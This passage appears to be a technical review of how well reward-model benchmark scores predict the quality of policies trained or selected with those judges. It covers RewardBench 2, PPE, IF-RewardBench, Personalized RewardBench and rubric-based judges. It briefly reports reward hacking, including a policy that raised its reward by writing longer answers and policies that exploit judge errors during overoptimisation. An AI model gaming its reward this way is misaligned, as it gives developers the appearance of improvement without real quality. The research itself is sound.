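An accuracy of 60 per cent gives a share of about 10 per cent, 75 per cent gives half, and 90 per cent gives about 90 per cent. If judges' errors were like this, a developer would need to know only a judge's accuracy, but the measured judges deviated from the curve. With one judge as the reference, the reference score barely fell as best-of-n optimisation went on. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, even though the accuracies were similar, so the judges evidently made different kinds of errors.

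Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate judges train better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions. The judges scored relevance, factuality or completeness. The researchers saved them at different points in their training to get a range of accuracies, for example from 49 to 69 per cent for relevance. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a judge in the middle of the range.

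The finding that moderately accurate judges train the best policies has had more influence than its evidence supports. The reference evaluators were three more reward models, with accuracies of 70 per cent for relevance, 78 for factuality and 71 for completeness, barely better than the best of the judges under test. An evaluator that gets nearly a third of its verdicts wrong can easily misplace the peak of policy quality when quality varies little with judge accuracy. Chen and colleagues also searched a grid of judges and training lengths for the best policy. Most of the grid used moderately accurate judges, so the best policy would often come from one of them by chance alone. Their explanation for the result also changes from task to task. The winning judge gave higher and more variable rewards for relevance, higher and steadier ones for factuality, and lower but more variable ones for completeness.

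Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes as the reference in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), includes 16,038 human votes between pairs of responses from 20 chatbots, and 2,555 prompts, each with 32 responses that a script can mark right or wrong. To validate it, they chose nine popular judges with high RewardBench scores and used each to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

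The training method was Direct Preference Optimization, or *DPO*. Each judge scored 16 stored answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the policy learned to prefer the judge's top answer to a randomly chosen lower-scoring one. Each judge finished scoring before training began, so training could not reward new responses that the judge would overrate.

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena results, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with those results. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the original Llama model, though by less than the margin of error. One of the four was trained with the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron judge, which ranked high on RewardBench, so a high rank there did not guarantee an improvement.

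Frick and colleagues also found that a judge's scores in its weak categories predicted the performance of the policy trained on it better than its average score did. They split the votes into categories such as hard prompts, coding and mathematics. When they summarised each judge by scores near the bottom of its range across categories, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. The increase is small, but the same tendency appeared for nearly every metric they tried, which is stronger evidence. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and they compared many combinations of metric and category before reporting the best.

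*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether judges prefer substance to style. The right and wrong responses come from the same model and differ by a subtle error, and each appears in a short, a detailed and a formatted version. For best-of-n, a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model answered coding and mathematics problems several times. Judges with higher RM-Bench scores improved its accuracy more, but the paper shows this only in a graph and gives no correlation coefficient. In PPO training the correlation was 0.55, against 0.21 for RewardBench. Both figures rest on four judges, each apparently counted three times (for mathematics, code and safety), so there is much less independent evidence than the number of plotted points suggests.

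### RewardBench 2 and best-of-16

The most informative of these studies is the validation of the benchmark in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties (treating equally good answers alike). In most domains, the judge must pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which reduces the risk that a judge has seen the tests later used to measure its policy.

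In the best-of-n check, a Tulu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, covering mathematics, code, factual recall, reasoning, chat and instruction following. Each of 113 judges then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The judges' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average test results of their selected answers. Scores in the Factuality domain correlated most strongly with the test results.

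One of the weaker correlations was with IFEval, which tests whether answers obey instructions that a script can check, such as a required format. Of the seven outcomes, it is the closest to following explicit criteria. Malik and colleagues point out that IFEval results also correlated less strongly with results on the other tests, so obeying precise instructions seems to be a partly separate skill. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means a good score on a general benchmark gives less assurance about this skill than about the others.

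The 0.87 also depends on which model wrote the answers. The Tulu model was an early version that had not yet gone through preference training, and Malik and colleagues chose it after trying three stronger ones. The stronger models' answers were more often all correct, which left the judges little to choose between and made the results less clear. The choice was sound because the experiment needed answers of varied quality, but developers mostly work with better policies, for which the correlation is probably lower.

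### RewardBench 2 and PPO

Malik and colleagues then used each of 17 judges to train the same Tulu model with PPO and measured the results on nine tests. The model averaged 54.1 before PPO. A version trained with DPO on the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3.

Twelve of the judges started from the same Tulu models as the policy and were trained on preferences over similar prompts. Three of these twelve were deliberately made worse by training on data with flipped labels. Two more judges started from Tulu but were trained only on the Skywork preference data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO. The last three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The best-of-16 figures average a different set of tests, so they are comparable only with one another.

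| Judges | RewardBench 2 score | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine sound judges, matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three bad judges, matched to the policy | 41.4, 22.1, 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 |
| Two judges trained on different prompts | 67.1, 65.8 | 57.0, 58.5 | 50.0, 49.2 |
| Three judges built on Llama Instruct | 72.6, 72.1, 69.5 | 54.5, 55.8, 56.4 | 56.4, 55.7, 54.7 |

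The nine sound judges trained policies of almost the same quality, although the judges' benchmark scores differ by nearly 19 points. The best policy scored 60.7, and its judge scored only 55.5 on the benchmark. The judge that scored 22.1, close to chance, left the policy's quality unchanged, and the one that scored 6.1 made it much worse.

The judge with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. A deliberately damaged judge with a score of 41.4 trained a better policy.

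Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each judge across a variety of training settings. A developer with a good way of testing checkpoints could do the same, but this hides overoptimisation. If one judge's policy peaks and then collapses while another's holds steady, their best checkpoints can look identical. Gao and colleagues found that good and bad judges differ mainly in that later phase, so some of the agreement among the nine may come from reporting only the best checkpoints.

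### Restriction of range

How strong a correlation looks depends on which judges a study includes. Suppose each extra point of benchmark score adds the same amount to the policy's quality, and unrelated factors add some scatter. Then

r² = variance due to the score / (variance due to the score + variance of the scatter)

where r is the Pearson correlation. The variance due to the score grows with the square of the spread in the judges' scores. If a wide range of judges gives r = 0.87, a set of judges whose scores spread only a third as widely will give about 0.51, even though a point of score is worth exactly as much as before. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*.

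The PPO results show an extreme case. The correlation between RewardBench 2 score and policy quality, calculated from the published figures, is 0.88 for the twelve matched judges and −0.26 without the three bad ones. The drop is larger than the formula alone would produce because the relationship isn't linear. Policy quality rises steeply with benchmark score among bad judges but is flat among sound ones.

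The correlation of −0.26 is not evidence that higher-scoring judges train worse policies, because the nine policies differ by at most 1.2 points, and rerunning the same training with a different random seed might change a policy's score by that much. *Why2Speak* (2026), which compares reward designs for a different task, found that results varied more between runs than between rewards, and argues that claims about which reward is better need several independent runs of each. The safest reading is that, for judges scoring between 49.8 and 68.5, the benchmark doesn't help predict which one will train the best policy.

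The correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is more robust. It is 0.91 across all 17 judges and still 0.65 without the three bad ones. Among the nine sound, matched judges it is 0.71, but most of that comes from the weakest of the nine, and without that judge it drops to about 0.35.

The benchmark does screen out bad judges, at least in this set-up. Somewhere between 41 and 50 points, the judges became good enough to train a policy about as well as any other matched judge. But developers seldom consider judges trained on flipped labels, and the candidates they do consider tend to have similar, high scores. In *R-Align* (2026), for instance, the judges' accuracies on one benchmark were all between 73 and 76 per cent, and their correlation with training results was 0.37.

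### The judge's lineage

In the RewardBench 2 results, the three Llama-based judges had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking among the Tulu model's answers, but they barely improved the same model when used to train it. Malik and colleagues repeated the runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and the gap remained. They conclude that the judge should come from the same model lineage as the policy, and advise developers to apply a high-scoring judge's recipe to their own model rather than download the judge itself.

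"Lineage" has a narrow meaning here. The Tulu models and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct count as different lineages even though they share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and differ only in their later training. If that difference is enough to make a judge less useful as a training reward, nearly every judge that a developer downloads or rents from another company would be a mismatch.

The same judges ranked the policy's answers better than any other judges in best-of-16, so an inability to rank them can't be the cause, at least at the start. The problem may appear later, when PPO has moved the policy to responses unlike those it first wrote. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Malik and colleagues had their judges rate answers from eight models to 977 prompts and found that judges slightly favor answers from their own base model's family. A judge that favors Llama's style might therefore push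 a Tulu policy toward that style instead of toward better answers. The spread of the rewards could also differ, and Razin and colleagues showed that this can slow training without affecting selection at all. The published results don't settle which of these explanations is right.

They also don't show how general the effect is, because they cover only three judges from one mismatched starting point, and other studies contain counterexamples. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 judge, from an unrelated model family, raised the Llama policy's Arena score from 1178 to 1204, though with DPO instead of PPO. Of the 13 judges that Shang and colleagues compared, a smaller InternLM2 judge produced the best OLMo policy, this time with a policy gradient method.

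The two judges trained on different prompts probably had a different problem, since they also did poorly in best-of-16. Judges trained on the Skywork data scored high on focus and safety but lower on factuality. In one pair of otherwise similar judges, the one trained on Skywork data scored 94 on focus and 63 on factuality, while the one trained on Tulu data scored 71 and 74. RewardBench 2 weights every domain equally, so a high focus score could offset a low factuality score, but none of the outcome tests measured focus directly. In this case the average score was misleading because it weighted the skills wrongly, and a developer could have anticipated the problem from the separate domain scores.

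### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Judges | Use of the judge | Outcome measure | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | 10, with varied label noise | Best-of-n | Reference judge | 0.75 |
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Reference judge | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 strong public judges | DPO | Human votes | 0.77 for PPE, negative for RewardBench |
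| Liu and colleagues | 4, with varied training data | PPO | Mathematics, code and safety tests | 0.55 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113, good and bad | Best-of-16 | 7 standard tests | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17, good and bad | PPO | 9 standard tests | 0.72 |

The most consistent pattern is that benchmark scores predict how well a judge selects responses better than they predict how well it trains a policy. This holds within the two studies that tested both uses on the same judges, which is better evidence than a comparison between studies. It also agrees with the theorem that a perfectly accurate judge is optimal for best-of-n but may still train a policy slowly. A more recent result on calling software tools, a narrow domain, is also consistent with the pattern. *ToolRM* (2025) tested 11 judges on choosing among 32 attempts at tool calls, written by six models. The judges' selection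 performance had an average correlation of 0.84 with their scores on the paper's benchmark, ranging from 0.62 to 0.94 across the six models. In this domain, the scores also predicted selection performance for larger models.

The range of judges tested explains much of the remaining difference between studies' results. Studies that include damaged judges report high correlations, while studies of strong public judges report low or negative ones. Frick and colleagues chose nine judges from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. This narrowed the range of RewardBench scores more than the range of any other score, which made the comparison somewhat unfair to RewardBench. Its negative correlation is therefore weak evidence of how it would rank a more varied group. The same caution applies to the negative correlations with RewardBench 2 that Shang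 and colleagues found for three of four policies, although their 13 judges covered a wide range of scores.

Benchmark scores can predict training results well when the benchmark matches the task. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 17 judges to train the same Tulu model that Malik and colleagues used, but with GRPO. Scores on M-RewardBench, a general multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in the results. Scores on a new benchmark of cultural knowledge explained more than 60 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. The judges came from several base models, so a mismatch in lineage doesn't always prevent a score from predicting results. These runs differed from those of Malik and colleagues in training method, prompts and outcome, so it is hard to say which difference mattered.

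Whether the choice of judge appears to matter depends on the outcome measured. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with judges of different sizes. Training with the largest judge (72 billion parameters) gave about 3 per cent higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than training with the smallest (7 billion), but results on code differed by less than 1 per cent. On open-ended chat, higher RewardBench scores didn't reliably give better policies, and susceptibility to reward hacking mattered more. The policy trained with the smallest judge raised its reward largely by writing longer answers. RewardBench can't reveal that tendency because its responses are fixed and haven't been lengthened to raise the judge's score.

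When a reference model decides the outcome, its similarity to the judge can inflate the correlation, as it probably did with the Skywork judges. In the experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues, the proxies and the reference model were trained from the same base model on nearly the same data, so a policy that exploited a mistake they shared would have counted as an improvement. Human votes and tests with known answers avoid this problem, which is a reason to give more weight to the results from Frick and colleagues and from Malik and colleagues, even though Frick and colleagues had only nine judges.

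### Judges that receive criteria

None of these experiments gave a judge a written criterion, so they apply to criterion-following scores only by analogy. The closest analogy is RewardBench 2's precise-instruction domain, which attaches a checkable constraint to each prompt, such as answering without the letter "u". The judge must find the one response out of four that obeys the constraint. The best judge overall scored 98.4 on the benchmark's focus domain but 66.3 on this one, where most of the top twenty judges scored below 50.

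PPE's results are similar. Its scripted part includes pairs of answers to IFEval prompts, one that satisfies the instructions and one that doesn't. All 15 judges in the published comparison chose correctly between 54 and 64 per cent of the time, while a baseline that judges answers by their length was right 52 per cent of the time. When every judge is this close to guessing, restriction of range will produce a weak correlation however valuable the skill is. The correlation between general benchmark scores and IFEval results may therefore be weak partly because general reward models were bad at checking instructions. A set of judges that includes some that are good at it could show a stronger correlation.

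Another reason criterion-following benchmarks could do better than general ones is that a developer who supplies a rubric knows what the policy is supposed to learn, so the test and the outcome measure can use the same kind of criteria. The cultural benchmark's advantage came from such a match. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes earlier validations, including the one for RewardBench 2, for relying on unrelated question-answering tests or on AI verdicts without tailored criteria.

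Some of the difficulties still apply to the judges that developers now prompt with rubrics, however. These judges are usually strong general models, so their scores will bunch near the top of any benchmark that isn't very hard. They also often come from a different company than the policy, so if the lineage effect is real and applies to prompted models, it would affect most rubric training. Whether it applies to them is untested, because all the judges in the PPO experiment were trained reward models.

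The worst-case result from Frick and colleagues also suggests summarising criterion-following scores by a judge's accuracy on its weakest criteria instead of its average accuracy. Of the two judges in the earlier example that both average 84 per cent, this measure would favour the one that is equally good at judging accuracy and jargon. That judge is probably the better choice only for a policy whose main fault is jargon.

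## Correlation studies of benchmarks that supply the criteria

Of the four criterion-following benchmarks described at the start, only IF-RewardBench comes with a reported correlation, across judges, between benchmark score and a practical outcome, and that outcome is selection, not training. A fifth benchmark, Personalized RewardBench, comes with correlations for both, but its judges never saw the criteria. Neither study tests whether a judge that applies written criteria well on a benchmark also trains a better policy when it applies them as a reward.

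### IF-RewardBench and best-of-8

Wen and colleagues published their test in March 2026. It ran as follows:

1. They sampled 300 new instructions from an online chat platform and removed any that closely resembled benchmark items.
2. For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight responses.
3. Human annotators broke each instruction down into a checklist of constraints and marked which constraints each response met.
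4. Each of 15 judges chose the best of the eight responses. If a judge tied several for first place, the researchers averaged over the tied responses.
5. The quality of a choice was the share of constraints that the annotators had marked as met.

Twelve of the judges were general language models and three were trained reward models. In the main condition, no judge saw the checklist. The reward models scored each response separately, while the language models compared all 28 pairs of responses. The researchers then converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

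Wen and colleagues measured the relationship with *Somers' D*, a rank correlation closely related to Kendall's tau. It is calculated from every pair of judges. A pair is concordant if the judge with the higher benchmark score also chose better responses, and discordant if that judge chose worse ones.

D = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / pairs with different benchmark scores

A D of 1 means the benchmark orders every pair of judges correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Fifteen judges make 105 pairs. IF-RewardBench orders 96 of them correctly and 9 incorrectly, so D = (96 − 9)/105, or about 0.83.

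Wen and colleagues compared this with three older tests of judges' instruction following: the adversarial part of LLMBar, the precise-instruction domain of RewardBench 2, and IFBench. Two different benchmarks are called IFBench. The one in this comparison comes from *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) and tests judges on 444 pairs of responses. The other comes from *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) and tests policies, using scripts to check whether their answers obey constraints, so a high score on it doesn't directly measure a model's ability as a judge. Wen and colleagues also use this second IFBench as a source of instructions for their own benchmark.

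The values below are calculated from each judge's published scores. The last column covers a second condition, in which the judge scored each response against the checklist. The three reward models could not do this, so the middle column repeats the main condition without them.

| Benchmark | No checklist, 15 judges | No checklist, 12 judges | With checklist, 12 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-RewardBench | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
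| LLMBar, adversarial part | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| IFBench for judges | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Without the checklist, IF-RewardBench is clearly the best predictor of the four. With the checklist, its lead over RewardBench 2 nearly disappears, since it reverses the order of seven pairs of judges and RewardBench 2 reverses eight. The other three benchmarks' scores are the same in every column because none of them used a checklist. IF-RewardBench's advantage is therefore smallest in the one condition that tests how judges apply criteria they are given.

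### What could inflate the 0.83

For both the benchmark and the outcome, annotators turn an instruction into a checklist, mark each constraint, and count a response as better when it meets more of them. If the annotators are lenient about tone, a judge that is lenient in the same way scores higher on both measures. If a response meets every constraint but gets a fact wrong, the mistake affects neither measure. The older benchmarks have no such link to the outcome, since their labels come from scripts, GPT-4o or other annotators. The shared method therefore probably inflates both the 0.83 correlation and the benchmark's lead over its rivals.

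The similarity between the test and the outcome is less of a problem for a developer who plans to train on checklists and wants a policy that meets them. For that developer, the similarity makes the test a good one, as it did with the cultural benchmark. The correlation is inflated only as evidence about broader quality.

Part of IF-RewardBench's lead may come from its size. It has more than five times as many prompts as the precise-instruction domain of RewardBench 2, which has only 160. With 160 prompts, a judge's accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the five of the 15 judges that scored between 38 and 42 per cent. Scores from larger tests are less noisy and so tend to correlate better with other measures, whether or not the test supplies criteria.

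The wide range of judges also raises the coefficient. Their benchmark scores without the checklist run from 0.000 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 0.513 for Gemini 3 Flash. Without the four language models that chose best, the coefficient falls from 0.83 to 0.75, so the result doesn't depend on a few outstanding judges. This drop is much smaller than in Malik and colleagues' PPO results when the three bad judges were left out. The rivals' coefficients fall further, to between 0.41 and 0.53.

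Having so few judges makes the coefficient unstable, but doesn't push it up or down. The outcomes also differ little. The best judge's choices met 85.7 per cent of the constraints, and those of the worst, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, met 79.6 per cent. Llama's benchmark score was no better than chance, so 79.6 per cent is probably close to what random choice would give. The best judge's gain over random choice would then be about 6 percentage points.

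If the 300 instructions had about five constraints each, like those in the benchmark, one percentage point is about 15 of 1,500 constraints. With the checklist, four of the seven reversals involve Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had the lowest benchmark score but chose slightly better responses than four other judges. The differences were at most 0.4 points, or about six constraints. Leaving out this judge raises the coefficient from 0.76 to 0.87.

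The 0.83 correlation is for selection, and it is probably too optimistic as a forecast for training. In both earlier studies that tested the same judges for selection and for training, benchmark scores predicted training less well than selection. The design does resemble training in one way, because all eight responses to an instruction come from the same model, as they do in a GRPO group. But best-of-8 tests only the judge's first choice, not the rest of its ranking.

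### When a higher score brought worse choices

Each of the 12 language models judged both with and without the checklist, so the same data can also be used to test what happens to a judge's choices when its benchmark score goes up.

With the checklist, all 12 scored higher on IF-RewardBench, and the average rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.31. But eight then chose worse responses to the new instructions, and the average quality of their choices fell from 82.4 to 81.8 per cent. The drop is small and may be noise, but such a large rise in benchmark score should have visibly improved the choices if the score measured what matters for selection.

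Ties are a likely reason. A score based on five yes-or-no verdicts can take only six values, so several of the eight responses will often share first place, especially if the judge misses violations. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, had an F1 of only 0.15 for unmet constraints. Comparing all 28 pairs of responses usually produces a finer ranking.

The benchmark's metric penalises ties less than selection does. Suppose four responses meet two, three, four and five of five constraints. One judge orders them correctly but ties the top two. Its tau-b is 0.91, and if it breaks the tie at random, its choice meets 90 per cent of the constraints on average. Another judge puts the best response first but reverses the worst two. Its tau-b is 0.67, but it always chooses the response that meets every constraint. Wen and colleagues don't report how often judges tied, so this explanation is untested.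 The 28 comparisons may also have helped because they gave the judge more chances to notice a difference. If ties are the cause, they would be a problem in GRPO training too.

The comparison also suggests that the 0.83 may simply reflect stronger language models doing better at every version of the task, rather than skill at applying a checklist. Among the 12 language models, the benchmark score with the checklist predicts selection without it at 0.85, as well as the score without the checklist does. It predicts selection with the checklist less well, at 0.76. If skill at applying a checklist drove the correlation, the matching conditions should correlate best. If general ability drives it instead, a benchmark can rank judges well, but raising one judge's score by changing its prompt or giving it a checklist need not make it more useful. Wen and colleagues' comparison includes no benchmark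 of general ability, which would have shown how much of the correlation comes from that ability.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) uses criteria that differ from user to user. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a short rubric of what the asker wanted from an answer. The judge must prefer an answer that follows the rubric to one that avoids it. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, and human raters found both good in general.

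By default, however, the judge receives only the question and an answer, not the rubric or the user's history, because the reward models were not trained to use them. The benchmark score therefore measures how well a judge predicts what a user wants, and the rubric only defines the right answer. With the rubric and the user's history, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 72–76 per cent to 98–99 per cent. A version of the benchmark that supplied the criteria would be too easy to show differences between strong judges.

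The researchers used six reward models as judges for the correlations, with a very small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. In best-of-16, each judge chose one of 16 answers from the policy. In the training test, each judge supplied the reward for PPO, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then graded the answers to the benchmark's questions against each user's rubric. The table averages the results over the benchmark's three subject areas. Without training or selection, the policy scored 13.6 out of 100.

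| Judge | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 70.9 | 22.6 | 33.3 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 68.5 | 18.7 | 14.2 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 66.9 | 19.0 | 16.5 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 66.8 | 18.9 | 9.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 65.9 | 17.9 | 7.7 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 54.4 | 21.9 | 32.9 |

The Spearman correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome is 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The researchers call this a strong correlation, but with six judges, about a quarter of random orderings would give a correlation of at least 0.37. They also compared their benchmark with two earlier sets of personal preferences, one from Chatbot Arena and one from PRISM, a survey of users in many countries. Those correlated at 0.09 with best-of-16 results, and at 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO results. The new benchmark does better on every measure they report, though all the comparisons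 use the same six judges.

The most impressive figure is an NDCG of 0.93 for PPO, against 0.66 and 0.70 for the other two sets. But this version of NDCG gives so much weight to first place that any ranking with the right judge on top scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. The 0.93 mostly reflects the fact that InternLM2-7B came first on the benchmark and also trained the best policy.

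The main failure is also due to one judge, InternLM2-1.8B. It scored by far the worst on the benchmark, barely better than guessing, but trained a policy almost as good as the best one. Without it, the PPO correlation would be 0.90. There is no good reason to exclude it, because a developer using the benchmark to screen out bad judges would have rejected the second-best reward of the six. An InternLM2 judge of this size also gave unpredictable results in Shang and colleagues' experiments.

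The researchers argue that their rankings are statistically sound because they measured each judge's accuracy on roughly a thousand pairs per subject area. A sample that size reduces the error in each judge's accuracy but doesn't eliminate it, and three of the six judges are within about one point of each other. It also doesn't show how the correlation would change with six other judges or a second run of PPO. The researchers take the rise from 0.26 to 0.37 as a sign that their benchmark predicts training even better than selection, but the whole rise comes from two Skywork judges swapping fourth and fifth place.

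The raw scores are more informative than the coefficients. In best-of-16, the answers chosen by each of the six judges scored higher than the starting policy's in every subject area. After PPO, two of the six policies were worse than the starting policy on average. The one trained with Skywork-V2-8B scored 36 on lifestyle questions but only 4 on arts and 2 on society, down from 12 and 14. These low scores suggest that training broke down, which is more likely without a drift penalty. The two judges were thus safe for choosing answers but unsafe as rewards. Skywork-V2-8B had the second-highest benchmark accuracy, so accuracy did not predict its failure as a reward.

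The Qwen grader agreed with human raters on 97.5 per cent of the benchmark's pairs, but those pairs were easy by design. Human raters scored the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for following the rubric, and the others about 1.5. Agreement on these pairs doesn't show that the grader can rank the answers of six half-billion-parameter policies, or that a policy trained without a drift penalty can't get high grades for bad answers.

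### RABench, PrincipleBench and RubricBench

The main results for RABench do not include a correlation across judges between benchmark score and policy performance. Yu and colleagues tested nine judges on the benchmark, with accuracies from 63.0 to 82.5 per cent, but trained policies with only two, their own judge and a Skywork reward model. Their own judge scored higher and produced the better policy, but with only two judges, the two rankings would agree half the time by chance.

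They also list the variance of each judge's scores, which is 123 for the Skywork judge and 1.5 for their own. Their judge grades from 1 to 5, while the Skywork scores have no fixed range, so the difference mostly reflects the choice of scale, which doesn't matter under GRPO.

For PrincipleBench, Wang and colleagues trained a policy with their own judge. This shows that a high-scoring judge can be a useful reward, but not whether a lower-scoring one would have been worse.

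Zhang and colleagues trained no policy and report no link between RubricBench scores and policy quality. Such a link would be hard to establish with the seven language models they tested as judges, because of severe restriction of range. With the human-written rubrics, six models scored between 82.5 and 85.3 per cent, and only GPT-4o mini was well behind, at 73.4.

The prompting method can affect a RubricBench score more than the choice of model. With the same human rubrics, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.6, 83.0 or 85.3 per cent under three published prompting methods, a wider spread than that between the six leading models. The score therefore describes a model together with a prompt, and it may not apply if a developer uses the same model with a different prompt as a reward.

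The order of the judges also depends on whether they receive a rubric. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked last of the seven without one, at 38.8 per cent accuracy, and second with the human rubric, at 84.9 per cent. Gemini 3 Pro went from first to sixth. Across the seven judges, the Spearman correlation between accuracy without a rubric and accuracy with the human one is −0.07. On IF-RewardBench, the equivalent correlation for 12 language models is 0.99.

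The difference between −0.07 and 0.99 is partly because the 12 judges on IF-RewardBench vary far more in ability. The choice of test items probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs in which the worse response looks better, which is why several judges scored below 50 per cent without a rubric. A judge's accuracy on such pairs without a rubric depends largely on how easily appearances mislead it, and the human rubric greatly reduces this problem. A developer who trains with rubrics on tasks like these would therefore learn little from validating judges without them.

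## Training runs steered by principles and rubrics

The papers that introduce criterion-following judges contain the most direct evidence about how well these judges work as rewards. Their researchers typically build a judge, score it on a benchmark, train a policy with it and report that the policy improved. Policies trained with higher-scoring judges are usually better, but not always, and the judges differ in much more than their scores.

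Four of these papers report enough detail to compare. Yu and colleagues built RewardAnything, which reads a principle and a group of responses and scores each response from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues built a judge that reasons about one response and one principle before answering yes or no. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026; not the group behind RM-Bench) built Rubric-RM from two fine-tuned models. One writes a rubric for the prompt, and the other uses it to choose between two responses. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write rubrics and another, the verifier, to check responses against them.

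| Judge | Static result | Policy and method | Outcome | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything | 81.9 on RABench (Skywork judge: 63.0) | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Fewer wrong refusals and gentler correct ones; better general answers | GPT-4.1 for general answers |
| Wang and colleagues' judge | 83.8 on PrincipleBench (traditional reward model: 89.5) | Qwen3-32B, GRPO | 55.6 on Arena Hard v2 (with the traditional reward model: 47.5) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
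| Rubric-RM | 70.1 average on ten tests (best rival of similar size: 61.7) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | 79.5 on IFEval (with a Skywork judge: 76.0) | Scripts |
| AdvancedIF verifier | F1 of 0.728 (before fine-tuning: 0.515) | Llama 4 Maverick, reinforcement learning | 58.1 on AdvancedIF (before training: 51.4) | o3-mini |

### Which policies moved toward the criteria

The clearest attempt to steer a policy with a written criterion is Yu and colleagues' safety experiment. They wrote a single principle with several goals: refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, and decline gently while offering an alternative. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 2,000 prompts with RewardAnything as the only source of reward.

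The test was XSTest, which contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts. The trained policy refused slightly fewer safe prompts than either the original model or a policy trained with a Skywork judge. It still refused most of the unsafe prompts, but more of its refusals were sympathetic and offered an alternative. The principle specified this kind of refusal, which a judge of general quality would have been unlikely to teach.

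Yu and colleagues chose the Skywork judge because it led on the safety part of RM-Bench, scoring 96.0 to RewardAnything's 90.2. On RABench's safety prompts, RewardAnything led with 84.4 to Skywork's 67.6. RewardAnything was the better reward in this experiment, which matches the ranking on RABench, the criterion-following benchmark, but not the ranking on RM-Bench, the general one. This is only one comparison, though the result makes sense when the goal is a particular way of refusing.

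The *OpenRubrics* results also suggest that criteria steered training. Liu and colleagues compared their policy with five others that start from the same Qwen2.5 model and use DPO. On IFEval, where scripts check whether responses follow explicit instructions, the starting model scored 77.3. The policy trained with Rubric-RM reached 79.5, and one trained with RLCF, an earlier method that also writes a checklist for each prompt, reached 78.6. The other four methods don't write checklists, and all lowered the score, to between 74.6 and 76.0.

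The policy trained with Rubric-RM averaged 48.6 on two tests of general quality, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, and the policy trained with a Skywork judge averaged 47.9. The two rewards were about equally good for general quality but differed by 3.5 points on explicit instructions, which is better evidence of steering than a higher score on everything would have been.

The evidence that Rubric-RM beats other checklist methods is much weaker. Its lead over RLCF on IFEval is 0.9 points, and with 541 prompts, chance alone can move a score by a point or two. On IFBench (the version that tests policies), Rubric-RM's policy scored 30.3 and RLCF's scored 28.2, a difference of about six prompts out of 300. Policies from another method, RLMT, scored between 22.4 and 22.8, and Rubric-RM's lead over them is harder to attribute to chance.

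In *AdvancedIF*, the policy learned to follow more of the instructions in its prompts. The benchmark has 1,645 conversations, each with an expert-written rubric, and a response succeeds only if it meets every item. Success rose from 60.7 to 66.4 per cent on complex single requests, from 51.0 to 56.4 on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, and from 42.4 to 51.5 on system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. On MultiChallenge, a separate test of long conversations, the score rose from 37.4 to 40.3, a gain of about eight prompts out of 273.

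These gains are in the direction of the criteria, but another language model, o3-mini, judged whether the responses met them. On IFEval, the one test scored by scripts, the score rose from 89.9 to 90.0. The starting model had little room to improve on IFEval, so this result neither confirms nor refutes the other gains.

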